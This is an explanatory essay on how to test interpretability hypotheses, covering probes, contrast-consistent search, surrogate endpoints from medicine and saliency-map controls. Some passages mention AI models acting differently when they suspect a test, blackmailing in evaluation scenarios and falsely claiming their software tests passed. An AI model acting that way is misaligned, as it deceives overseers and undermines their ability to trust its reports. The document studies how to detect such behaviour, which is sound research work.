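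Two more terms help make a hypothesis precise. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. For example, "this layer's part in refusal" could mean either how well the layer's activations predict refusal or how much the refusal rate changes when researchers replace them, which are different estimands. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1 for any result.

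If the shop's researcher tests only messages full of capitals, "anger" and "shouting" will stay in the same equivalence class, however accurately she measures the effect of subtracting her direction. Joshi and colleagues call an estimand identifiable if it has the same value for every hypothesis within a class and different values for different classes. By measuring it, she can learn which class is right, but not which hypothesis within the class.

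### What an accurate probe establishes

Research on probes shows that even presence can be hard to establish. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that an accurate probe may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the activations. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model, and part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or verb.

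A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
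|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, and it learned random tags nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), so they may have been more accurate only because the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read.

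*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the control task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control gives it only one tag, so a probe can do no better than memorise the tags and guess the most common one for unknown words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest code for the labels given the activations. This code is longer when the probe needs more data or a more complicated rule. According to the paper, researchers who use this measure don't need to tune the probe for selectivity.

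*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a more direct problem when it tested a method that prompts the language model for the answer instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. Activations that identify each word contain what a probe needs to look up that word's random tag. A high control score is still a useful warning, but researchers can't attribute all of it to the probe.

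### From presence to use

Even a perfectly selective probe would be evidence only that a property is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until linear classifiers did hardly better than guessing the most common label. Then they counted how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with the result of deleting the same number of random directions.

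Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly, which was easy because it could see the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Words right after random deletion (%) | Words right after deleting the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
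| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

The probe found the starts of phrases with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the most common label. Yet deleting this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Deleting the directions that predict the 12 part-of-speech tags did far more damage than deleting random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses something in those directions. The evidence for dependency labels, which describe how a word relates grammatically to another, is much weaker because the team deleted nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletion was almost as destructive.

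To check whether they had deleted too much, Elazar and colleagues also gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. Performance recovered for most properties, but only to 74 per cent for dependency labels, so the deletion had probably removed other things too.

A claim that a model does *not* use some information also needs a scope. Elazar and colleagues' experiment concerns what a linear classifier can find in BERT's final layer, and they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while random deletion lowered it to 57.5. This small difference suggests that the information was not entirely irrelevant.

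### Searching for knowledge without labels

Elazar and colleagues could label parts of speech, but nobody can label what a model knows, as opposed to what people think is true. In 2023 Burns and colleagues proposed a method that does without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a yes-or-no question and forms two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It then trains a probe p on the model's activations to minimise

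$$\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which prevents the probe from outputting 50 per cent every time. Burns and colleagues argued that knowledge should have this structure and that few other features of a model would.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can also achieve zero contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss. Suppose h is 1 when a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text makes both terms of the loss zero. The loss therefore cannot distinguish a probe that tracks knowledge from one that tracks whether the number of letters is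 even.

The proof doesn't show that training would ever find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. Using activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, CCS and two standard unsupervised methods were good at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, now separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

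In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what someone called Alice thought of each review, with her opinion chosen at random. The methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out a rival explanation for their own result, that the probe may only have detected whether the two sentiment words in the prompt matched, without tracking Alice's beliefs.

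A third experiment makes that rival less worrying. The task was to name the topic of a text. In the examples, Alice answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company, with the explanation that she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't give her view on the test question. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answers she would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers.

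These results cast doubt on the inference that CCS has found knowledge when its loss is low, but they don't show that it never finds knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to face the same difficulty. Representing the beliefs of many different people can help a model predict what they write, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. More consistency conditions might exclude "Banana" and "Shed" without excluding Alice's opinion.

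### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu, who proposed in 2026 that authors list the assumptions behind their causal claims, summarize the general problem as "Validation is not identification." A validation metric measures what happened in a test, while an identification assumption is what must be true for that result to single out one mechanism. For example, CCS achieves a low loss, but concluding that it has found knowledge requires assuming that nothing else in the model would achieve a low loss.

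The same gap appears with SAEs. If steering with an SAE feature changes a model's behaviour, the feature matters causally. To conclude that the feature is one of the model's basic units, researchers must also assume that the SAE found the model's own units rather than just one of many ways to divide up its activations. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 test of this assumption by Leask and colleagues, who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in the larger SAE were absent from the smaller one.

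Two audits tried to measure how common such gaps are. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the level of the causal ladder that each paper's method could reach with the level its wording implied. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Most were one level too strong, typically because a paper described the result of activation patching as "the circuit". Another 12.4 per cent of all claims were two levels too strong, as when a paper used a probe to say that a model "encodes" something.

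The audit measures wording, and its authors say it should not count as evidence that the findings are wrong. They ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". When they excluded 12 cases that rested only on conventional phrases, the figure fell to 47 per cent. Their scoring rules also treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, whereas their checklist for other researchers treats it as a claim of association. Some of the gaps would disappear under the checklist's standard.

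Language models did most of the scoring. When seven models scored the claims again using the same instructions, their agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was below the threshold of 0.6 that the team had set beforehand. Individual models rated between 34 and 66 per cent of the claims as too strong. "About half" is a fair summary, but a more exact figure would depend on the scorer.

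Lin and Liu first selected ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation metric as causal support without separating it from identification, and three more did so in part. In a larger set of 30 papers, two people also found no such section. They counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how the team resolved disagreements.

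The coders of the larger set saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract can't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so "none of 30" is weak evidence, even if it is probably close to the truth. Agreement between the coders, measured by Cohen's kappa (again 0 for chance and 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed assumptions to 0.56 on the type of claim. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules could equally explain it.

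### Rewriting a hypothesis

Designing a test can be harder than thinking of a hypothesis. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tested whether a system called HYVE could explain 163 small-network components whose true roles the experimenters knew. When stronger language models ran HYVE, they usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often at later stages, when they wrote incomplete test plans or faulty code, or left hypotheses unresolved.

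Suppose the shop's researcher begins with "The model has an anger feature in layer fifteen that controls its apologies." A "feature" could be a neuron, a direction or an SAE feature, and "controls" could imply use, role or uniqueness. The sentence also doesn't mention which messages it covers or what result would count against it. She could rewrite it like this:

In this version of the model, a direction in layer 15 carries information about whether a customer is angry, and later layers use it when the model begins its reply to an email in English. On 200 angry but politely worded messages, subtracting the direction will reduce the share of replies that open with an apology by at least 30 percentage points. Subtracting any of 20 random directions of the same length will reduce it by less than 5 points. Answers about opening hours will stay the same.

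The thresholds here are invented, but she should fix hers before running the test. She claims that the model uses what she identified and that its role is limited, but not that it is the only thing with that role, and she makes no claim about other languages or later versions of the model.

Her rivals make different predictions about what will happen to apologies when she subtracts the direction, provided that she tests more than one kind of message:

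| What the direction might represent | Angry but polite messages | Calm complaints that normally get an apology | Requests to draft an apology to a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's anger | Fewer apologies | Little change | Little change |
| Capitals and exclamation marks | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Any complaint, angry or calm | Fewer apologies | Fewer apologies | Little change |
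| The apology that the model is about to write | Fewer apologies | Fewer apologies | Fewer apologies |
| Nothing relevant, but any change of this size disrupts apologies | Fewer apologies | Fewer apologies | Fewer apologies |

She cannot tell a direction for apologies from a general disturbance by choosing among these three kinds of message, so she also needs the random directions.

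## Choosing a proxy and checking that it tracks the target

A researcher with a precise hypothesis still has to choose the task that will test it. Google DeepMind's question, whether success would convince her of progress on the real goal, is easier to answer honestly if she splits it into several that somebody else could check:

- Does success on the proxy depend on the same mechanism as success on the target?
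- Do the test inputs resemble the inputs that matter?
- Is there a cheaper way to succeed?
- Has anyone measured the proxy and the target side by side, and did they change together?

The work on Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness shows that a model can satisfy a proxy without changing in the way researchers intended. The researchers wanted the model to stop acting on a suspicion that it was being tested, and an obvious proxy is whether it stops mentioning that suspicion. According to Google DeepMind's account of the work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, many steering vectors stopped the remarks completely without leading the model to blackmail anyone in the tests, whereas another vector did lead to blackmail. Those many vectors may have removed only the habit of mentioning tests, or they may have removed the suspicion itself, with the other vector adding the misbehaviour. Counting the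 remarks can't distinguish between these explanations because the count would be the same under both.

The researchers have to choose vectors by how well each one suppresses awareness, and leave the misbehaviour rate alone until the end. They want to find out that rate, so they can't also use it to choose vectors, for instance by picking whichever one produces the most blackmail.

Test inputs can differ from real ones in ways that are hard to fix. If a laboratory has a language model write thousands of test conversations, the model under test may recognise that a language model wrote them. The test would then differ from real use in the respect that the researchers are studying. The shop's researcher has an easier job because she can use old customer emails.

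Checking the mechanism can take more work than the test itself. Suppose the goal is to detect deception in future systems, and the proxy is to detect current models' lies in ordinary work, such as when a user asks whether the model faked its software tests. A model that wrongly claims its tests passed may be confused rather than lying, so a detector that flags the claim may be detecting confusion. Google DeepMind therefore wants researchers to find natural examples and establish that they are something like deception before building a detector. It considers it reasonable to postpone research on lie detection until better examples turn up.

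Researchers can investigate the first three questions by thinking hard about the task and running a few extra tests. The last question requires measurements of the target, which interpretability researchers seldom have. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades and have worked out much of the theory.

### Surrogate endpoints and the arrhythmia trial

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients, usually because it is available sooner. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that in one type of early breast cancer it takes about 6 years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for a fifth to die, so a trial that counts relapses as well as deaths could finish in about half the time.

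The best-known warning comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, and these patients are more likely to die of heart problems. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, and the trial tested whether this would prevent sudden deaths. Its organisers randomised only patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug, so the treatment had worked on the proxy for every participant before the comparison with placebo began.

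NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early and still could not explain the extra deaths when they published the final results.

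Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from this case. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the standard reading, taken from Howick, that the case shows statistical evidence is better than mechanistic evidence for clinical decisions. Holman replies that the drug industry's financial interests distorted the evidence, so the case can't settle which kind is better. Interpretability researchers can learn from the case without resolving that dispute, because the theory that extra beats cause sudden death was plausible but still no substitute for counting deaths.

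Doctors may later have made the opposite mistake. The trial enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack who had at least six extra beats an hour. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. Whether the inputs are alike matters just as much when a proxy has failed.

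### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a good surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists the four conditions that put this into practice. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, they are

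$$P(T \mid Z) \neq P(T), \qquad P(S \mid Z) \neq P(S), \qquad P(T \mid S) \neq P(T), \qquad P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

In words, the treatment affects the outcome, the treatment affects the surrogate, the surrogate predicts the outcome, and the surrogate accounts for all of the treatment's effect on the outcome. The equation is Shogenji's screening-off condition, with the surrogate as the middle step of the chain.

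For a proxy task, Z could be the choice of method, S its score on the proxy and T its performance on the target. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions may get the same score as one that tracks deception. Knowing which method produced the score then still helps predict T, so the equation fails and the proxy is not a surrogate in Prentice's sense.

If S has only two values, such as pass and fail, Shogenji's result applies directly. If passing predicts a good outcome and the treatment makes passing more likely, the treatment must make a good outcome more likely.

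This guarantee does not hold when the surrogate can take more than two values. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) points out that a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's criteria and still mislead unless monotonicity is also guaranteed, roughly that more of the surrogate always means more of the outcome. An invented example with blood pressure shows why.

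| Blood pressure | Risk of death (%) | Untreated patients (%) | Treated patients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 5 | 40 |
| Normal | 2 | 45 | 30 |
| High | 8 | 50 | 30 |

The risk of death depends only on blood pressure, so the surrogate captures everything the drug does. Among untreated patients, deaths generally rise with blood pressure, because hardly any of these patients have low pressure. The drug lowers average pressure, but the death rate rises from 5.5 to 7.8 per cent because the drug pushes many patients past normal into the dangerous low range. A steering vector can overshoot in the same way. A vector that makes a reckless model more cautious may, at greater strength, make it refuse harmless requests while its average caution score keeps rising.

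Few surrogates could meet the criteria anyway. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement that the surrogate explain the entire effect a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A marker may also meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another. Similarly, a benchmark that works well for comparing probes might work poorly for fine-tuned detectors. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, concludes that the criteria remain conceptually important but have limited practical use.

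### The surrogate paradox

The arrhythmia drugs are the standard example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that a surrogate can pass tests under either of the two main statistical approaches and still carry some risk of the paradox. The paradox is a practical example of how one claim can support a second, and the second a third, without the first supporting the third.

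Buyse and colleagues describe three ways a surrogate can predict the outcome in individual patients even though a change in the surrogate doesn't predict a change in the outcome. Each probably has a counterpart in interpretability.

The treatment may also affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy. A cancer drug can shrink tumours, but if its toxicity grows along with that benefit, patients may live no longer. Likewise, ablating a direction might reduce lies on a benchmark but damage the model's ability to detect its own mistakes.

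The surrogate and the outcome may share a cause. Patients with mild disease tend to do well on both, whatever treatment they get. Similarly, if training SAEs on more data makes them both reconstruct activations more accurately and find more useful features, the two will be correlated across a collection of SAEs. But a new design could improve reconstruction without making the features more useful.

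People may also act on the surrogate. If a tumour hasn't disappeared by the time of surgery, doctors may prescribe stronger treatment afterwards. This helps the patients whose first drug did badly, so survival differs less between the first drugs, or not at all. Buyse and colleagues consider this arguably the most important of the three. The same could easily happen at an AI company. If a training method produces models with worrying scores on a deception probe, the company may give those models extra testing and repair, and they could end up as honest as the others. Someone who compared the probe scores with the honesty of the released models would then conclude that the probe was useless.

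An average can also hide harm. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues on how many individuals might be harmed while their surrogate results look favourable. The equivalent for a language model would be a steering vector that makes replies more honest on average but less honest on, say, medical questions.

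### Why correlation across patients is not enough

Because of these problems, statisticians distinguish two kinds of evidence for a surrogate. Patient-level evidence shows that patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes. Trial-level evidence shows that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome. One trial with enough patients can provide patient-level evidence, but trial-level evidence requires many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

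If trial *i* finds an effect α on the surrogate and an effect β on the outcome, the analyst can fit a line through the results of all the trials:

$$\beta_i = a + b\,\alpha_i + e_i$$

The error e is the part of each trial's effect on the outcome that the line doesn't predict. R² is the share of the variation in β that the line predicts. It is 1 if the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome and 0 if the two effects have no linear relationship. Buyse and colleagues report very different R² values for different cancers.

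| Patients | Surrogate | Final outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs given before surgery | No tumour left at surgery | Event-free survival | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0–0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs given after surgery | Disease-free survival | Survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, older analysis | Survival without progression | Survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
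| Advanced colorectal cancer, newer analysis | Survival without progression | Survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |

In the first row, patients with no tumour left had 0.44 times the hazard of relapse, death or a similar event that other patients had, which is useful to a doctor advising a patient. But how well a drug cleared tumours was almost no help in predicting whether it would improve event-free survival. Critics objected that the analysis covered only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments in varied patients, and some argued that the patient-level result should be enough. Buyse and colleagues reject that second argument whatever the faults of the analysis, because a correlation between patients can't show what happens when a treatment changes the surrogate.

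The second row is a success, although the analysts left out one outlying trial to get that result. The two rows on colorectal cancer show that a good surrogate can deteriorate. In the older trials, patients had few further treatments once their cancer progressed. Later patients had more, so their survival depended much less on the first drug's effect. A drug with a new mechanism could also break the relationship between the surrogate and survival.

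According to *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments, IQWiG, treats a correlation of 0.85 or more between treatment effects as strong support for a surrogate and one of 0.7 or less as weak support. These thresholds correspond to R² values of about 0.72 and 0.49. The newer colorectal result would therefore count as weak support, although anyone relying on the older one would have been very confident.

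In interpretability research, the "patients" might be transcripts and the "treatments" might be changes to a method. Suppose a team's lie detector scores deceptive transcripts higher than honest ones. This is patient-level evidence, and it supports using the detector to sort transcripts. To use its benchmark to improve the detector, the team needs trial-level evidence. It could try ten changes, such as using a different layer or more training data, and check whether the changes that help most on the benchmark also help most on a small set of realistic examples of deception, which are hard to collect.

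A high trial-level R² would justify using the benchmark to choose between methods, but it would not show that the detector and the deception share a mechanism. Buyse and colleagues warn that even a high correlation doesn't mean the surrogate is on the causal path to the outcome. To support a claim about a mechanism, the researcher still has to rule out rival explanations.

### Comparisons of proxy and target in interpretability

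*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted framework for judging surrogates, which ranks the evidence in three levels, from biological plausibility to patient-level association to trial-level association. Only the equivalent of plausibility supports most proxy tasks in interpretability. Two studies went further and compared proxies with something closer to the target.

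In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) studied explanations meant to help people make decisions with an AI system. The target was how well a person and the system decide together. Researchers had often used easier measures, such as whether people can predict the system's output from its explanation, or how much they say they trust the system. The prediction task is the kind of simplified human test that Doshi-Velez and Kim placed in the middle of their scheme.

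The team ran two online experiments and one in-person study in which participants thought aloud. Results on the prediction task did not predict results on the decision task. Participants' ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed either, even when they gave those ratings after making real decisions with the system's help. Three studies are too few to show how often such proxies fail, but they show that researchers can't assume the proxy and the target will agree, even when the two tasks look this similar.

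In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues recommend measuring whether an explanation improves people's decisions, speed or reliance on a system's outputs, which usually means experiments with people. They cite 2025 work by Spillner and colleagues suggesting that explanations do not reliably help. They also distinguish accuracy from usefulness, since an explanation can describe a model accurately and still be useless to a doctor who can't understand it.

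SAEBench (2025) comes closer to trial-level evidence. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of different designs and scored them on eight measures, including the usual internal metrics and tests of interpretability, how cleanly an SAE separates concepts, and practical uses such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Each design is a sort of treatment, with results on both the internal metrics and the tasks. SAEs that improved on the internal metrics did not reliably improve on the tasks. The Matryoshka SAE, which arranges its features in nested groups from general to specific, did slightly worse than other designs on the usual metrics but much better at separating concepts, and its advantage grew with the size of the SAE.

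The practical tests in SAEBench are themselves proxies, so the benchmark can show that reconstruction error predicts their results poorly, but not that their results predict anything else well. Practical results can also conflict. SAE probes have a poor record on unfamiliar data, but Google DeepMind cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information. In that study, the SAE was still outperformed when the data were only in English.

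*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies the medical method of trial-level surrogacy to the offline tests that developers run on systems built from language models. The question is whether those tests are enough to justify releasing a change. Interpretability researchers could copy the design wherever it is practical to measure the target a dozen times.

### The dispute over internal metrics

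Google DeepMind rejects lowering SAE reconstruction error as a proxy task because it sees no clear real-world goal that this would advance. An SAE with no error would be wonderful, but the team considers that highly unrealistic, and nobody knows what a smaller, nonzero error implies about what the SAE can do. The team wants people to judge even the most ambitious reverse engineering by its results on tasks.

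Four days after that post, Leo Gao defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao is a member of OpenAI's interpretability team but was giving his own opinion. He agrees that a field needs measurable feedback but thinks that internal metrics more demanding than reconstruction error can provide it.

One proxy measures the quality of features. Researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real activations in the model with the predictions. If the explanations are right, the model should perform about as well as before. Another, called causal scrubbing, tests whether a circuit, a proposed set of parts and connections, accounts for a behaviour. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever their hypothesis implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If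 performance collapses, the hypothesis has left something out.

Gao admits that none of these metrics is fully reliable. The strictest ones researchers can think of give every existing method a score of zero, so people use weaker versions and try to work up to stricter ones. He also thinks incentives discourage stricter metrics, because a researcher who adopts one may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than an older one. To address this, he suggests that the field value rigour more.

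As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's circuits with the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 in 2022, which contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team's test is also somewhat stricter. To switch off everything outside the circuit, the team replaces each activation with its average over all the pretraining text, rather than over prompts for the same task, which would preserve whatever those prompts have in common. But the team trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas Wang and colleagues analysed an existing model, so part of the improvement comes from studying easier models. Gao concedes that this makes the results harder to compare, though he guesses that the approach can be extended to existing models.

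He supports the link between these metrics and safety with an argument rather than paired measurements. He argues that someone who knows why a safety technique works has a better idea of which changes would break it. Working without that knowledge is like fixing software by switching settings at random until the fault goes away, with no idea when it might return. One commenter on his post doubts that anyone could reach the understanding this requires. The commenter says that being certain of an answer about a model would mean ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it, and no human can hold that much detail. Even approximate answers are hard to trust, the commenter adds, because models tend to compensate for damaged parts.

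The DeepMind team has the stronger case on reconstruction error, and SAEBench supports their position. The benchmark provides much less evidence about Gao's stricter metrics. If every method scores zero on a metric, researchers can't validate it by comparing methods, because the scores don't vary. Scores on the weaker versions do vary, so researchers could check whether circuits that score better on them also lead to better predictions of how a model will behave on new inputs.

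The answer also depends on the target. If a researcher claims that a circuit produces a behaviour, causal scrubbing tests something very close to that claim, and an outside task may be further from it. If she claims that her method will help catch a deceptive model, a faithful circuit for a simple behaviour is weak evidence, and she needs to show that the method catches something.

### Targets that nobody can observe yet

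Many of the goals behind this research concern models that don't exist. Medical statisticians have a similar problem. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) considers a case where researchers measured both the surrogate and the outcome in Study A, but only the surrogate in Study B, and want to know whether the paradox is present in Study B. They can't tell from Study B's data, so the method examines how well the conclusion would hold up if the relationship found in Study A changed.

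A laboratory could do the same with current models as Study A and future ones as Study B. Suppose that, across a dozen changes to a lie detector, the gain on realistic deception is about 0.6 times the gain on the benchmark, minus 3 points. A change that gains 20 points on the benchmark should then gain about 9 on realistic deception. If the 0.6 fell to 0.15 on a future model, the expected gain would be zero, and below that the change would do harm. So the change should still help if the relationship loses less than three-quarters of its strength, provided that the 3-point penalty stays the same. These numbers are invented, and the calculation can't predict how much the relationship will really change, but it gives people who disagree about future models a specific threshold to debate.

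A laboratory can get some evidence on that by recording how well its proxy predicted the target on each past generation of models and checking whether the relationship is stable or fading. A stable record would raise confidence, but the colorectal trials showed that a long run of success can end when circumstances change, so it wouldn't guarantee that the proxy will predict the target on a very different kind of system.

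Researchers can also design a proxy task to reproduce something that will make the future problem hard. For example, people may be unable to judge the outputs of a model much more capable than they are. To simulate this, Google DeepMind suggests that researchers never read the outputs of the model they are studying and show them only to a weaker model. This tests whether a method works without a competent human judge, but not whether it works on a superhuman model's internals.

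The choice of setting matters for the same reason. The team prefers to study problems that already occur in frontier models, and it asks for a more convincing proxy task when a project uses a toy model, a tiny language model such as the smallest GPT-2, or a model deliberately trained to misbehave. It worries that people will study quirks of these models that don't carry over to frontier models. This preference rests on the assumption that the first really dangerous systems will resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon. The team accepts that anyone who expects something very different should be less enthusiastic about its work, and about nearly all experimental safety research.

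Sometimes no available proxy is good enough. Current models mostly reason in words that people can read, but future ones might reason in vectors instead. Google DeepMind considers it extremely important to detect deception in such reasoning, but is too unsure what those models will look like to study the problem productively now. In such cases it usually recommends waiting until more capable models provide a better proxy, although this leaves researchers less time to find a method that works.

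## Baselines, controls and proxies chosen afterwards

Even a well-chosen proxy gives weak evidence if it succeeds about as often when the hypothesis is false as when it is true. The shop's researcher has guessed how often her proxy would succeed if her hypothesis were false, but she can measure this for one rival hypothesis, that her direction is no better than a random one. Suppose she subtracts 20 random directions, each as long as her own, and one of them also cuts apologies by 30 percentage points. A random direction then succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. If success has a probability of 0.9 under her hypothesis, the likelihood ratio against this rival is 18. If 15 of the 20 had succeeded, the ratio would be 1.2, and the same fall in apologies would barely favour her hypothesis over the rival.

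The random directions are a control, a version of the test without the hypothesised mechanism, so any success must have another cause. A baseline is a simpler method given the same task and resources, such as a line in the prompt telling the model not to apologise. She needs the control to learn whether her direction represents anger, and the baseline to learn whether it was worth the effort to find.

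A control can rule out only the alternative explanation it was designed to test. Even if all 20 random directions fail, her direction could still represent capitals and exclamation marks.

### Saliency maps on untrained networks

The best-known control in interpretability tests saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working back from the output layer until the whole network was random. They also randomised individual layers on their own. Two of the methods they tested, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced essentially the same maps however much of the network was random. Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed because their maps changed.

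In another control they shuffled the training labels. The network memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero as relevant, although the network had learned nothing about what makes a digit a zero.

People had found saliency maps convincing because the maps traced the outline of the bird or the digit, where a person would also look. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data. They also found that people can miss changes in a map by looking at it. With integrated gradients, the bird stayed visible after they had randomised many layers. But when they accounted for whether each pixel counted for or against the classification, the correlation with the original map fell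 to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of the check depends on the images. When a picture contains one bird on a plain background, a good explanation and an edge detector both highlight the bird. The paper used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed. A control is informative only on inputs where the hypothesis and its rival predict different results, which is why the shop's researcher needed angry messages without capitals.

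### Randomising the model and randomising the tool

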